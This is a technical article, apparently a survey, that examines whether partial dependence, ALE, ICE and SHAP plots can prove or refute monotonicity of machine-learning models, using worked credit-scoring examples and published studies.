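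If the required domain contains all six cells of the table, the fall in the PD curve changes from a false alarm to a correct sign of a violation, because a new account's score drops from 1 to −5 when its late payments go from one to two. The false pass remains false, because the larger domain still includes the two observed comparisons in which the score falls.

### Few comparisons to check

If a reviewer instead uses only inputs that occur in the data, strong correlation leaves few pairs that differ in just one feature. The six cells form six pairs that differ only in late payments, but the data contain just two of them, and neither lets the reviewer compare zero late payments with two.

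Correlation limits how far one continuous feature can move while the others stay fixed. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, fixing one leaves the other with 44% of its usual standard deviation. At 0.99, only 14% remains. On such data, the requirement covers small changes in the feature but almost no large ones.

Kronseder gives a real example using daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The data include both the actual temperature and the "feels like" temperature, which are almost perfectly correlated. In a model with only one of them, the PD curve showed a clear effect on rentals. With both in the model, each curve was flatter, and neither seemed to show the real effect of temperature. To check monotonicity in the actual temperature, a reviewer would have to raise it while holding the "feels like" temperature fixed. Hardly any two days in the data differ in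 that way, so the data do little to determine how a model divides the effect between the two features.

### Can the plot stay within the data?

Grömping recommends drawing ICE curves along with the PD curve and marking each row's actual prediction with a point. In the false-alarm example, the points on the curve for new accounts would be at 0 and 1, and a reader could see that the drop to −5 lies beyond them. Hooker and colleagues draw each ICE curve as a solid line only where the feature's value is plausible given the row's other values. This requires knowing how the features vary together, which they did because they had simulated the data. An analyst with real data has to estimate it, which becomes hard with many features.

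The solid parts can also be short. A reviewer can use them to check the model row by row within the data, but they don't produce a single curve for the feature.

Hooker and colleagues warn that averaging only the solid parts can be strongly misleading. Suppose the data contain four kinds of borrower. New accounts with zero and one late payments score 1 and 0, and old accounts with one and two score 5 and 4. More late payments lower the score for both new and old accounts, but the averages at zero, one and two late payments are 1, 2.5 and 4, so the restricted curve rises. Old accounts have both more late payments and higher scores, so the effect of account age appears as an effect of late payments. Apley designed ALE plots to avoid this confusion without leaving the data, by averaging changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves.

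## Do accumulated local effects plots solve the problem?

Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots solve part of the problem. They stay closer to the data than partial dependence plots do, so a fall in the curve usually points to a violation near real cases. But they still average over cases, so a rising ALE curve can hide as many violations as a rising partial dependence curve. With wide intervals, they also use feature combinations that nobody has.

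### Adding up small changes

Take income as the feature. Apley calculates the curve like this:

1. Cut the observed range into K intervals at points z₀ < z₁ < … < z_K. Apley places the cuts at quantiles, so each interval has about the same number of rows. Each interval includes its upper end, and the lowest observed value counts in the first interval.
2. For every row, run the model at both ends of the row's interval, leave the other features alone, and subtract. For a borrower who earns 30,400, in an interval from 30,000 to 31,000, the difference is the prediction at 31,000 minus the prediction at 30,000.
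3. Average the differences over the rows in each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Shift the whole curve up or down so that its mean over the data is zero.

Before the shift, the formula is

ALEⱼ(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) · Σᵢ [f(zₖ, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) − f(zₖ₋₁, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾)]

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to the one that contains x, and the inner sum over the nₖ rows in interval k. For a smooth model, as the intervals narrow, this approaches an integral of average slopes, ∫ E[∂f/∂xⱼ | Xⱼ = z] dz, where the average at z is taken only over cases whose feature value is z.

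A plot of the average prediction at each feature value, which Apley calls an M plot, is simpler than an ALE plot but includes the effects of correlated features. If the model is x₁ + x₂² and x₂ is nearly equal to x₁, the M plot for x₁ shows roughly x₁ + x₁². An ALE plot averages differences between predictions instead. Each difference here is (zₖ + x₂²) − (zₖ₋₁ + x₂²) = zₖ − zₖ₋₁, because the x₂² terms cancel.

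In Apley's two simulations, where extrapolation distorted the PD curves, the ALE curves were close to the true effects for the 100-leaf tree and in all 50 repetitions with neural networks. ALE also takes less computation, because it needs only two model runs per row, regardless of the number of intervals. For a boosted tree model trained on census data from 30,162 people, an ALE curve took about 9 seconds and a PD curve with 100 grid values took about 9 minutes.

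### What a fall in the curve proves

The one-way result for PD also holds for ALE, because each step of the curve is an average of prediction changes for single rows. If the curve drops by 3 points across an interval, the prediction for at least one row in that interval drops by 3 points or more between the two ends.

The ALE version gives a better counterexample because the row's actual value lies inside the interval, so both inputs are within one interval's width of a real case, whereas a fall in a PD curve may come from a row whose actual value is at the other end of the range.

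The two inputs still have to belong to the required domain. Suppose the domain limits years of credit history to age minus 18, and a 20-year-old has 1.5 years. If the interval runs from 1 to 3 years, step 2 evaluates the model on a 20-year-old with 3 years of history, which the domain excludes. A fall that depends on such inputs can be a false alarm. Narrower intervals make such false alarms rarer.

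### What averaging still hides

In the earlier 80/20 example, a late payment adds 2 points for most applicants and subtracts 3 for the rest, and every interval has the same mix of the two groups. The ALE curve therefore rises by 1 point per late payment, as the PD curve does, and gives the same false pass.

*RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) makes this point with the formula that Goldstein and colleagues used for ICE plots, in which the slope in X₂ is +5 for half the cases and −5 for the other half. The ALE curve for X₂ is flat. To show how much the individual effects vary around the average, *RHALE* adds a band for the standard deviation and, below the curve, plots the distribution of slopes in each interval. In this example, the slopes cluster at −5 and +5.

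For checking monotonicity, the distribution is more useful than its mean and standard deviation. The 80/20 example has a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 2, but so does a monotone model that adds 5 points for 20% of applicants and nothing for the others. Only the 80/20 example's distribution extends below zero, which shows that it isn't monotone.

Apley's census example shows how easily a reader moves from the average to a general claim. The model predicts the log-odds that a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and Apley describes the prediction as increasing monotonically with education level, which is correct for the average curve. For working hours, Apley also uses a second ALE plot to examine the interaction with age. For 75-year-olds, the interaction term falls by 0.5 between 35 and 80 hours a week, but adding the main effect gives a net rise of about 0.6. Apley concludes that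 longer hours go with a higher predicted probability at any age.

This is a better check than the main curve alone, because it would reveal an age group with the opposite pattern. But it still averages over the model's ten other features, and it compares only two values of working hours. Zhu and Apley (2025) suggest measuring what such plots leave out in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*. They add up all the main effects and pairwise interactions and calculate what share of the variance in the model's predictions the sum explains. If that share is close to 100%, interactions among three or more features matter little overall, but a violation that affects one applicant in a thousand would hardly change it.

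### Extrapolation within an interval

ALE moves each row only to the ends of its own interval, but that can be far enough to take it outside the region where the data lie. In Apley's simulations, the gap between x₁ and x₂ has a standard deviation of about 0.07. If both features run from 0 to 1, ALE with five equal intervals moves some points by almost 0.2, nearly three standard deviations. With 50 intervals, the largest move is 0.02, which hardly matters.

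Features that take few values don't allow such narrow intervals. In the earlier example of four kinds of borrower, where PD gave a false pass, one more late payment lowers the score by a point in both observed comparisons. The interval from zero to one late payment contains three of the four kinds. Both kinds of new account have a difference of −1. The model gives a score of −3 to old accounts with no late payments, a combination that doesn't occur, so old accounts with one late payment have a difference of +4. The mean is +2/3. The interval from one to two contains only old accounts with two late payments, which have a difference of −1. The ALE curve therefore rises by 2/3 and then falls by 1, showing only one of the two falls.

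Which fall the curve shows depends on which end of each interval is included. Gkolemis and colleagues include the lower end instead of the upper. Borrowers with one late payment then move to the second interval, and the averages become −1 and +2/3. The curve now shows the fall that was missing before, but no longer shows the other one.

The ALE curve for the model that gave a false alarm in PD also depends on the convention. When intervals include their upper end, the curve rises by 1 at both steps, which is correct for the observed borrowers. When they include their lower end, the second step uses the score of −5 for new accounts with two late payments, and the curve falls by 4/3. Quantile intervals on a feature such as income rarely have this problem, but for counts with three or four values, an analyst should calculate the curve both ways.

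### Is ALE itself flawed?

Grömping objects to what ALE measures, even when a model is correct everywhere and extrapolation does no harm. The test case is the earlier linear model, in which the slope in x₂ is 0.1x₁ − 0.5 and the two features have a correlation of −0.9. For any fixed x₁, the prediction is a straight line in x₂. The PD curve is also straight, with a slope of 0.5. The ALE curve bends:

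ALE(x₂) = constant + 2.3x₂ − 0.018x₂²

The ALE curve for x₂ bends because rows with a low x₂ tend to have a high x₁, which makes the slope in x₂ steeper there than in rows with a high x₂. With a correlation of +0.9 the curve bends the other way, and with no correlation it is the same straight line as PD. Grömping argues that ALE moves part of the interaction into the main effect whenever a feature interacts with a correlated one, and calls ALE plots "conceptually flawed" and "defective" for this reason. M plots similarly move the effects of correlated features into the main effect, and they are widely rejected for it.

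Apley had already discussed a similar case, the model x₁x₂ with two standard normal features and a correlation of ρ. PD for x₁ is zero everywhere, while ALE is ρ(x₁² − 1). Apley defends the ALE result by noting that the slope in x₁ equals x₂. If ρ is large and positive, that slope is mostly positive where x₁ is positive and mostly negative where x₁ is negative, as with a quadratic curve, so ALE describes what the model does around the actual cases. Apley adds that nobody should read main effects alone when interactions are strong, which makes the dispute "largely academic". Grömping replies that the same reasoning would excuse M plots.

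The dispute is about which curve should be called the "main effect". For a reviewer looking for violations, however, ALE's sensitivity to correlation can help. The model x₁x₂ is not monotone in x₁. Its PD curve is flat and does not show this, but for positive ρ its ALE curve falls wherever x₁ is negative, which proves that the prediction does not always rise with x₁. In Grömping's linear model, raising x₂ lowers the prediction for the fewer than 1% of rows with x₁ below 5, yet the PD line still rises. The theoretical ALE curve turns downwards at an x₂ of about 64, because the rows there have a low x₁. An analyst might still miss this downturn, since only about five of the 2,000 rows lie beyond that point, and an interval with many more rows would average the fall away.

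Partial dependence (PD) plots work better than accumulated local effects (ALE) plots when the requirement covers inputs outside the data. If it covers new accounts with two late payments, for example, the model behind the false alarm does violate it. That model's PD curve falls, which reveals the violation, but its ALE curve doesn't fall if each interval includes its upper endpoint.

Grömping accepts that PD has a severe extrapolation problem and shows a case where ALE does better. For the random forest with the nearly flat PD curve, the ALE curve rose clearly in the middle of the range, as the forest's predictions did near the actual rows. It fell slightly at both ends, which Grömping attributes to a shortage of data there. The falls still matter to a reviewer, because the forest lowers some predictions as x₂ rises, close to real rows.

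### How large are the errors in the curves?

A plotted curve comes from a finite number of rows and a model that may be wrong. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, compare it with the curve that the true function behind the data would give. They divide the expected squared error into these parts:

- Model bias is the systematic difference between what the learning method produces and the truth.
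- Model variance comes from the training sample and from chance in training, so it is the amount by which the curve would change with a new model.
- Estimation bias is a systematic error in calculating the curve of a given model. PD has none if the rows are new to the model. ALE has some if intervals are empty or too wide.
- Estimation variance comes from the choice of rows used to draw the curve.

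For PD, estimation variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rows. For ALE with K equally filled intervals, it shrinks roughly in proportion to K/n, because each average uses only n/K rows. Both variances depend on the feature's interactions in the fitted model. If it has none, every row gives the same change in prediction, so the choice of rows does not affect the shape of the curve.

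Heiß and colleagues tested this on three simulated problems: a small one with a correlation of 0.9 between two interacting features, a standard benchmark with independent features, and a physics formula for wave interference. They fitted well-tuned and deliberately overfitted versions of two models: boosted trees and a more regular model that sums smooth functions of single features and pairs of features. They used 1,250 or 10,000 rows and repeated every combination 30 times. They drew the curves from the training data, from a held-out fifth of the data, or by cross-validation. For cross-validation, they fitted five models, drew each one's curve from the fifth of the rows it had not seen, and averaged the five curves.

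The table gives the variance of the curves for one interacting feature in the benchmark problem, for boosted trees and 1,250 rows:

| | Training data | Held-out fifth | Cross-validation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PD, tuned model | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| PD, overfitted model | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.046 |
| ALE, tuned model | 0.034 | 0.094 | 0.030 |
| ALE, overfitted model | 1.02 | 4.66 | 0.66 |

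Held-out data did worst in every row of the table, and by far the worst for ALE, because the sample was small. A fifth of 1,250 rows is 250, which leaves about 2.5 rows for each of roughly 100 intervals, and about 8% of the intervals will be empty by chance. Heiß and colleagues found that any bias from drawing the curves from training data was negligible, even for overfitted models. They consider training data safe, and often preferable because there is more of it.

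A separate test without any fitted model varied the sample from 10 rows to a million. PD's error fell at about the expected rate for a feature with interactions. For a feature without them, PD's error was negligible at every sample size, and ALE's error dropped sharply once there were as many rows as intervals.

In the problem with correlated features, ALE was much more accurate than PD. For the tuned boosted model with 1,250 rows, the mean squared error for one of the correlated features was 0.28 for PD and 0.016 for ALE, with each curve estimated from the training data and compared with its own true curve. This result agrees with Apley's simulations. Heiß and colleagues note that they covered only problems with few features and two types of model.

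### Which errors matter for one fixed model?

Most of this error is irrelevant to certification, because model bias and model variance describe how far the fitted model is from the truth, or from other models that training might have produced. Certification takes the fitted model as given, as Zhu and Apley also do.

For the same reason, it matters little whether the rows come from training or held-out data. They only supply inputs for the model, and the calculation doesn't use the actual outcomes. More rows are better because they cover a wider range of inputs.

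Cross-validation is the wrong choice here, although it often did best in the simulations, because it averages the curves of five models and a lender uses only one model. If four of the curves rise by 2 points across an interval and the fifth falls by 1, the average rises by 1.4 and hides the fall. The lender also normally uses a sixth model, fitted to all the data, which none of the five curves describes.

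The remaining errors arise in calculating this model's own curve. Estimation variance doesn't weaken the proof from a fall in the curve. The fall is an exact average of differences in the model's predictions for the rows in that interval, so at least one difference is negative, even if another sample would show no fall. Removing the variance wouldn't make a rise conclusive, as the 80/20 example shows. Estimation bias matters more. An empty interval has no average, so any line the software draws across it isn't evidence about the model. In a wide interval, a prediction can fall by 3 points and then rise by 5, but step 2 records only the net gain of 2.

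### How many intervals?

In estimates of the average effect, wide intervals blur real changes in the curve, while narrow ones contain few rows and give noisy averages. Gkolemis and colleagues show both problems in an example with 60 rows, where the effect follows a wave over half the range and is flat over the rest. Five equal intervals missed the shape of the wave, and 50 gave very noisy estimates. Their method, which chooses interval widths automatically, made six narrow intervals for the wave and one wide one for the flat part.

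This is a sensible way to estimate an average, but it can make violations harder to find. Each step of the curve is an average over one interval, and a typical setting requires every interval to contain at least 5% of the rows, so the curve has at most 20 steps. In the example with slopes of +5 and −5, the method merges the whole range into one interval with an average slope of zero.

Some of the noise is useful to someone looking for violations, because each fall in the jagged curve is a real violation by the model, even though the curve is a poor estimate of the average effect. In the 80/20 example, an interval with one row shows a fall 20% of the time, and an interval with five rows shows one about 6% of the time. Apley used 500 intervals for the 30,162 people in the census data, or about 60 rows each. At that size, roughly one interval in 10,000 would show a fall, so the curve would look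 monotone.

*DALE* (2022) avoids extrapolation, even in wide intervals, for smooth models such as many neural networks. It replaces the difference between the ends of the interval with the model's slope at each row's actual position. If the average slope in an interval is negative, the slope at some real row must be negative, so there is a counterexample arbitrarily close to that row. Decision trees can't use this method because their slope is zero except at jumps. Averaging the slopes can still hide violations.

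### Confidence bands

Some software packages draw a confidence band around the ALE curve. Okoli (2023) reviews their methods in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques*. PyALE assumes that ALE values follow a t distribution, for which Okoli finds no basis. Others resample the rows with replacement and recalculate the curve each time. The feature's intervals have to stay the same for every sample, because quantiles shift between samples and averages over different intervals can't be combined.

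Okoli distinguishes between resampling only the rows and also refitting the model to each new sample. He recommends refitting for small data sets, and it suits researchers who want to generalise beyond the data. But the results then depend on other models too, so only resampling with the model fixed is relevant to certification.

Even that band measures only how precisely the data determine the average change, which is not what the reviewer is asking about. It narrows as rows are added. With 100 rows in an interval, the 80/20 example has a 95% band of about 0.6 to 1.4 points for the rise per late payment. With 10,000 rows, the band is 0.96 to 1.04, but a fifth of the applicants still lose 3 points with each late payment. The spread of individual effects that Gkolemis and colleagues plot would stay at 2 points however many rows there were.

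A significance test has the same limitation. Okoli reports that Messner (2023) uses the Mann-Kendall test to judge whether an effect is monotonic. This test counts how many pairs of points in a series rise and how many fall. It would show a perfect upward trend in the ALE curve of the 80/20 example.

### Looking at the differences before averaging

The information missing from the curve is already available after step 2. A program can list every row's difference and report the negative ones without running the model again. For the four kinds of borrower, the differences are −1, −1, +4 and −1, so the list shows both falls, whereas the curve shows only one.

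Zhu and Apley also avoid averaging too early, but their goal is to measure how important a feature is. They add up individual differences along paths through the data, which gives a collection of curves instead of one, and use the variance of that collection as the importance score. The score captures interactions that an ordinary ALE curve averages away. But a variance has no sign, so a reviewer can't tell from the final score whether any of the curves fall.

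If none of the differences are negative, the model has passed one comparison per row, each across a single interval and close to a real case. ICE curves check more comparisons but require more computation and more extrapolation. In the earlier example with ten features and 1,000 rows, the ALE differences cover at most 1,000 of the required comparisons, while ICE curves cover up to 9,000.

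## What does a SHAP dependence plot say about monotonicity?

A SHAP dependence plot can't prove that a model is monotone, and a fall in the plot usually doesn't prove a violation. The plot can fall from one point to the next even if the model is monotone everywhere, and it can rise throughout even if the prediction falls in every comparison that the data contain. However, with the usual version of SHAP, a negative value for a row that has the feature's highest value does prove a violation. A fall in a PD or ALE curve also proves one, as long as the required domain contains the inputs used to compute it.

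### Dividing a prediction among the features

In game theory, the Shapley formula divides a shared cost or gain among the members of a group. SHAP treats the features as the members and divides the difference between one row's prediction and the average prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe an intuitive way to calculate it. Start with all of the row's feature values unknown and reveal them one at a time in random order. Each feature gets the change in the expected prediction when its value becomes known. Its SHAP value is the average of these changes over all orders:

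Φⱼ(x) = Σ_S [|S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of features, S runs over all sets of features that exclude j, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. With two features, this is

Φ₁ = ½ · [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ · [v({1,2}) − v({2})]

The versions of SHAP differ in how they average over the unknown features:

- Interventional SHAP, also called marginal SHAP, takes them from the rows of a background data set, regardless of the known values.
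- Conditional SHAP averages only over cases that match the known values.
- Tree-path SHAP works only for trees. It averages over the branches of each tree, like scikit-learn's "recursion" method for PD.

The Python package shap uses the interventional version for trees if the user supplies background data, and the tree-path version otherwise (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*). Two analysts can therefore get different plots from the same model.

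The word "interventional" comes from causal inference. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) explain in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* that some researchers also let a change in one feature affect the others, as it might in the real world. The simpler version, which leaves out these effects, is the relevant one for monotonicity because the definition holds all other features fixed.

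Interventional SHAP values are partly built from the PD and ICE curves in earlier sections. In the two-feature formula, the first bracket is the PD curve at the row's value, minus the average prediction. The second is the row's own ICE curve at that value, minus the curve's average over the background data. With d features, each of these two terms has a weight of 1/d, so in a ten-feature model the row's own ICE curve gets only a tenth of the weight. The remaining weight goes to terms that use artificial inputs, which combine some of the row's values with values from background rows.

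### Why neighbouring points can't be compared

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced TreeExplainer, a method for calculating exact SHAP values for tree models. It is fast enough to explain every row of a data set, and these explanations can be combined into plots of the whole model. A dependence plot covers one feature, plotting each row's SHAP value for that feature against the feature's actual value in that row.

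Each point in a SHAP dependence plot represents a different person, so the plot doesn't show how a prediction would change if one person's age changed. Two people of different ages probably also differ in blood pressure, cholesterol and the model's other features, and the SHAP value for age depends on all of these. Günther and colleagues describe a doctor who sees a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient's age and a value of about zero for a 53-year-old's. These values don't show that the model would predict a higher risk of heart disease if the first patient were older, though the doctor might conclude that they do.

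A small example shows how the comparison can fail. Let f = x₁ · x₂, and let the data be the four rows (0, 0), (0, 0), (3, 8) and (5, 0). Since x₂ is never negative, raising x₁ never lowers f. Both features have a mean of 2, and the average prediction is 24/4 = 6.

For the row (3, 8), the expected prediction is 3 × 2 = 6 if only x₁ is known and 2 × 8 = 16 if only x₂ is known. The actual prediction is 24. The interventional SHAP value of x₁ is therefore ½(6 − 6) + ½(24 − 16) = 4. For (5, 0), the same calculation gives ½(10 − 6) + ½(0 − 0) = 2. Both rows at x₁ = 0 have a value of −3.

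So the plot rises from −3 to 4 and then falls to 2. The fall occurs because x₂ drops from 8 to 0 between the two points, so it would be wrong to read it as a violation of monotonicity. The SHAP value would have risen from 4 to 14 if x₂ had stayed at 8, and from 0 to 2 if x₂ had been 0 in both rows.

### Demand monotonicity

Sundararajan and Najmi use the term "demand monotonicity" for the property behind these last two comparisons. If f is monotone in a feature and only that feature rises, the feature's attribution (its share of the prediction) must not fall. The name comes from cost sharing, where someone who demands more of a service should not pay less.

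Interventional SHAP has this property. The term v(S) doesn't depend on xⱼ, because feature j is still unknown. The other term, v(S ∪ {j}), is an average of predictions in which feature j has the value xⱼ. If f is monotone, none of these predictions falls when xⱼ rises, so the SHAP value doesn't fall either. Sundararajan and Najmi prove this for a version that fills in unknown features from a single reference input, called the baseline, and observe that averaging over many baselines preserves the result.

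Conditional SHAP does not have the property. Their counterexample is f = 100x + y, with the rows (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally common. Raising y from 0 to 1 always adds 1 to the prediction. The table gives the SHAP value of y for the two rows with x = 1. It includes ManifoldShap, which Taufiq and colleagues propose as a compromise. ManifoldShap averages like interventional SHAP, but only over inputs in the region where the data lie, which here is the three observed rows.

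| Version | y = 0 | y = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interventional | −0.67 | 0.33 |
| Conditional | 16.08 | −7.92 |
| ManifoldShap | 16.00 | 0.33 |

In conditional SHAP, y = 0 implies x = 1, so the prediction is 100, well above the average of 67.3. Conditional SHAP attributes part of that difference to y, although the difference comes from x. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that a user could wrongly conclude that the model isn't monotone. ManifoldShap has a milder form of the same problem, because the inputs it may use change with y.

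An analyst therefore has to choose between interventional SHAP, which preserves monotonicity but uses feature combinations that may not exist, and the two versions that stay within the data, whose plots can fall even when the model is monotonically increasing in the feature.

Conditional SHAP is also hard to calculate because the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones must be estimated, so some of the dips in a conditional plot may be estimation errors. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) compares many estimation methods. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables, was usually the most accurate, but tree-based methods did slightly better for models with jumps.

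Using the raw data without smoothing can be worse still. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if a row shares none of its feature values with any other row, all of its features get the same attribution. If this holds for every row, each feature's dependence plot shows the difference between each prediction and the average prediction, divided by the number of features.

Tree-path SHAP can also fail. In the earlier tree where the "recursion" method failed, tree-path SHAP gives late payments a value of 1.5 for people with few of them and −1.5 for people with many, although having many always adds 1 to the output. Interventional SHAP correctly gives −0.5 and 0.5.

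### A sign test that works

Suppose a row has the highest value of feature j in the background data. If f is monotone in j, replacing any background row's value of j with this one can't lower the prediction, whatever values the other features have. Every difference v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) is an average of such changes, so none is negative, and the interventional SHAP value of j can't be negative for this row. By the same argument, it can't be positive for a row with the lowest value.

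If a dependence plot breaks either rule, the model isn't monotone on the inputs used in the calculation. A program can find a counterexample by searching the sets S and the background rows for a replacement that lowers the prediction. With ten features, there are 512 sets for each background row. The test works equally well for probabilities and log-odds, because one rises whenever the other does.

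In the product example, the SHAP value at the highest x₁ is 2, so the test correctly detects no violation. In the 80/20 example, suppose equal numbers of applicants have 0, 1, 2 and 3 late payments. The minority whose scores fall by 3 points per late payment have a SHAP value of −1.5 at three late payments, so the test detects the violation.

The conditional and tree-path versions both fail this test on monotone models, giving the values of −7.92 and −1.5 above. An analyst who doesn't know which version the software used can't rely on the sign.

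The required domain must also contain the artificial inputs. The model behind the earlier false alarm in PD assigns a score of −5 to a combination that nobody has. Because of that score, old accounts with two late payments, the maximum, get a SHAP value of −0.75. Like the fall in the PD curve, this is a correct warning only if the requirement covers all six combinations.

### How a rising plot can hide violations

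Analysts often smooth the points to make the trend easier to see. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), which models background light in Hubble Space Telescope images, averages SHAP values within a moving window. It shades a band around the averages and treats any line that fits inside the band as compatible with the SHAP values. This is a sensible way to summarize a trend, but it does not show what happens to individual predictions.

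In the 80/20 example, the average effect of a late payment is +1 point. Each applicant's SHAP value combines this average and the applicant's own effect in equal parts. The points for the majority lie on a line with a slope of (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, and those for the minority on one with a slope of (−3 + 1)/2 = −1. The raw plot shows both lines. Smoothing merges them into a single line that, like the PD curve, rises by 1 point per late payment and hides the minority's falling scores.

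Even the raw plot can make a non-monotonic model appear monotonic. Suppose the minority loses only 1 point per late payment instead of 3. The average effect is then 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4, and the slopes of the two lines are 1.7 and 0.2. Both lines rise, so the model passes the sign test, even though a fifth of the applicants still lose a point with every late payment.

When features are correlated, the disagreement can be complete. Here is the model behind the earlier false pass in PD, with the interventional SHAP values for late payments:

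| Late payments, account | Score | SHAP value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, new | 1 | −0.875 |
| 1, new | 0 | −0.625 |
| 1, old | 1 | 0.625 |
| 2, old | 0 | 0.875 |

The SHAP value rises from each row to the next, both within each type of account and overall, but the score falls in both comparisons that hold the type of account fixed.

The SHAP values of the other features explain the difference. A row's SHAP values add up to its prediction minus the average prediction, and changing one feature can change all of them. When a new account goes from zero late payments to one, the SHAP value of late payments rises by 0.25 but that of account type falls by 1.25, so the score drops by 1. A dependence plot for late payments shows only the 0.25 rise.

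Günther and colleagues found the same pattern in a boosted tree model trained on a public heart-disease data set. For one patient and the 50 most similar ones, the SHAP values for age rose with age. But when the researchers varied the patient's age and held everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell. They conclude that reading a plot as evidence of monotonicity is valid only for additive models.

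One proposed method adds a warning to the plot. It calculates the ICE curve for every row in the neighbourhood, shifts each curve to pass through its row's SHAP point, and draws the upper and lower limits of all the shifted curves as dotted lines. If the limits are far apart, the SHAP values don't describe how the prediction changes with the feature. Wide limits would alert the doctor in the example. Narrow limits still don't certify monotonicity, because a curve can dip between them and 50 patients are only a small part of most required domains.

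### What colour and interaction values add

Many SHAP plots colour each point by a second feature. In the product example, colouring by x₂ would show that the points at 3 and 5 have very different values of x₂, so the fall between them does not prove that the model violates monotonicity. In the 80/20 example, colouring by group would separate the rising line from the falling one. But colour shows only one other feature, and it would not reveal the two false passes above in which both groups' lines rise.

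*Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) compares SHAP plots with PD and ICE plots on the Friedman function, a standard test formula. Both kinds of plot showed that the effect of x₁ depends on x₂, but the SHAP plots did not clearly show that both effects are nearly flat when x₁ and x₂ are small. According to the paper, this is because SHAP values describe contributions to single predictions and do not show the effect of changing an input.

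Vertical scatter at a given feature value is a sign of interaction in interventional SHAP, but in conditional SHAP, correlation between features can remove the scatter while the interaction remains. *InstaSHAP* (2025) illustrates this with f = x + xy and two standard normal features. If their correlation is 1, the conditional SHAP value of x is ½(x² + x − 1), a single curve with no scatter, even though f contains the interaction xy.

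SHAP interaction values divide a feature's SHAP value into a main effect and one interaction term for each other feature. The interaction between two features is split equally between them. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) defines these values for tree models and gives the example of systolic blood pressure, whose effect depends strongly on age. Removing the interactions leaves the points for blood pressure with very little vertical scatter.

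For the product example, the division looks like this:

| Row (x₁, x₂) | SHAP value of x₁ | Main effect | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0), twice | −3 | −6 | 3 |
| (3, 8) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (5, 0) | 2 | 4 | −2 |

The main effect rises steadily, so it no longer gives a false alarm. But with two features, the main effect is the PD curve minus the average prediction, so it hides violations the same way the PD curve does.

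The interaction values contain the missing information, because the SHAP value of x₁ includes only half of its interaction with x₂. Adding the other half gives the row's centred ICE value, which is 8 for (3, 8) and 0 for (5, 0). With two features, an analyst could reconstruct points on the ICE curves this way, but running the model directly is easier.

### Which attribution methods preserve monotonicity?

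Demand monotonicity concerns one feature at a time. In *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, Chen (2023) asks which attribution methods preserve demand monotonicity and two other kinds, which compare a more important feature with a less important one. Strong pairwise monotonicity requires that an increase in the more important feature always raise the prediction at least as much as the same increase in the less important one, as in Chen and Ye's rule about seriously and moderately late payments. Weak pairwise monotonicity requires this only when the two features start from equal values.

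Chen studies baseline Shapley, the version of SHAP with a single baseline, and integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The pairwise tests compare attributions per unit of each feature, for example per late payment.

| If the model is monotone, does the method guarantee that ... | Baseline Shapley | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
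| the attribution never falls when only that feature rises? | Yes | No |
| the attribution is never negative above the baseline? | Yes | Yes |
| the more important feature gets at least as much per unit (weak pairwise, equal values, zero baseline)? | Yes | Yes |
| the more important feature gets at least as much per unit (strong pairwise)? | No | Yes |

The "No" in the first row is justified by the counterexample f = x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂). This function is monotonically increasing in both inputs when they are positive, but with x₂ = 1 and a baseline of zero, the integrated-gradients attribution of x₁ falls from 0.25 at x₁ = 1 to about 0.19 at x₁ = 3. This happens because changing x₁ changes the whole line along which the method adds up slopes.

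Shapley values can also suggest a violation of pairwise monotonicity where there is none. Chen's example is f = log(1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂), in which increasing x₁ always raises f more than increasing x₂ by the same amount. At (4, 1), baseline Shapley attributes about 2.7 to x₁ and 1.3 to x₂, or about 0.7 and 1.3 per unit, so x₂ wrongly appears to matter more. Chen found the same false alarm in a credit model built to satisfy strong pairwise monotonicity.

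Each "Yes" in the table can serve as a test, because a result that breaks the guarantee proves a violation. Chen applied integrated gradients to an unconstrained neural network trained on public credit data, for a borrower with three payments more than 90 days late and one that was 60 to 89 days late. The method attributed less per payment to the 90-day payments than to the 60-to-89-day payment, which proves that the network violates strong pairwise monotonicity. But the line from the baseline to this borrower passes through fractional numbers of late payments, so the violation may involve inputs that no borrower could have.

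The same network shows that a model can pass a test without being monotonic. When Chen added a second payment 30 to 59 days late to this borrower's record, the predicted probability of default fell by 0.015, which violates ordinary monotonicity. Yet the baseline Shapley attribution for that feature was positive and rose with the extra late payment, as it would for a monotonic model. Chen concludes that explanations can help with debugging but that it is better to start with a monotonic model.

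Later work extends the guarantees without changing their direction. In *Explaining Risks*, Chen (2025) divides up a financial model's risk, such as the standard deviation of its output, rather than a single prediction. Whether the model is monotone has no bearing on these attributions. If the only input, x, follows a standard normal distribution, the models f(x) = x and f(x) = −x have the same risk, although one rises with x and the other falls.

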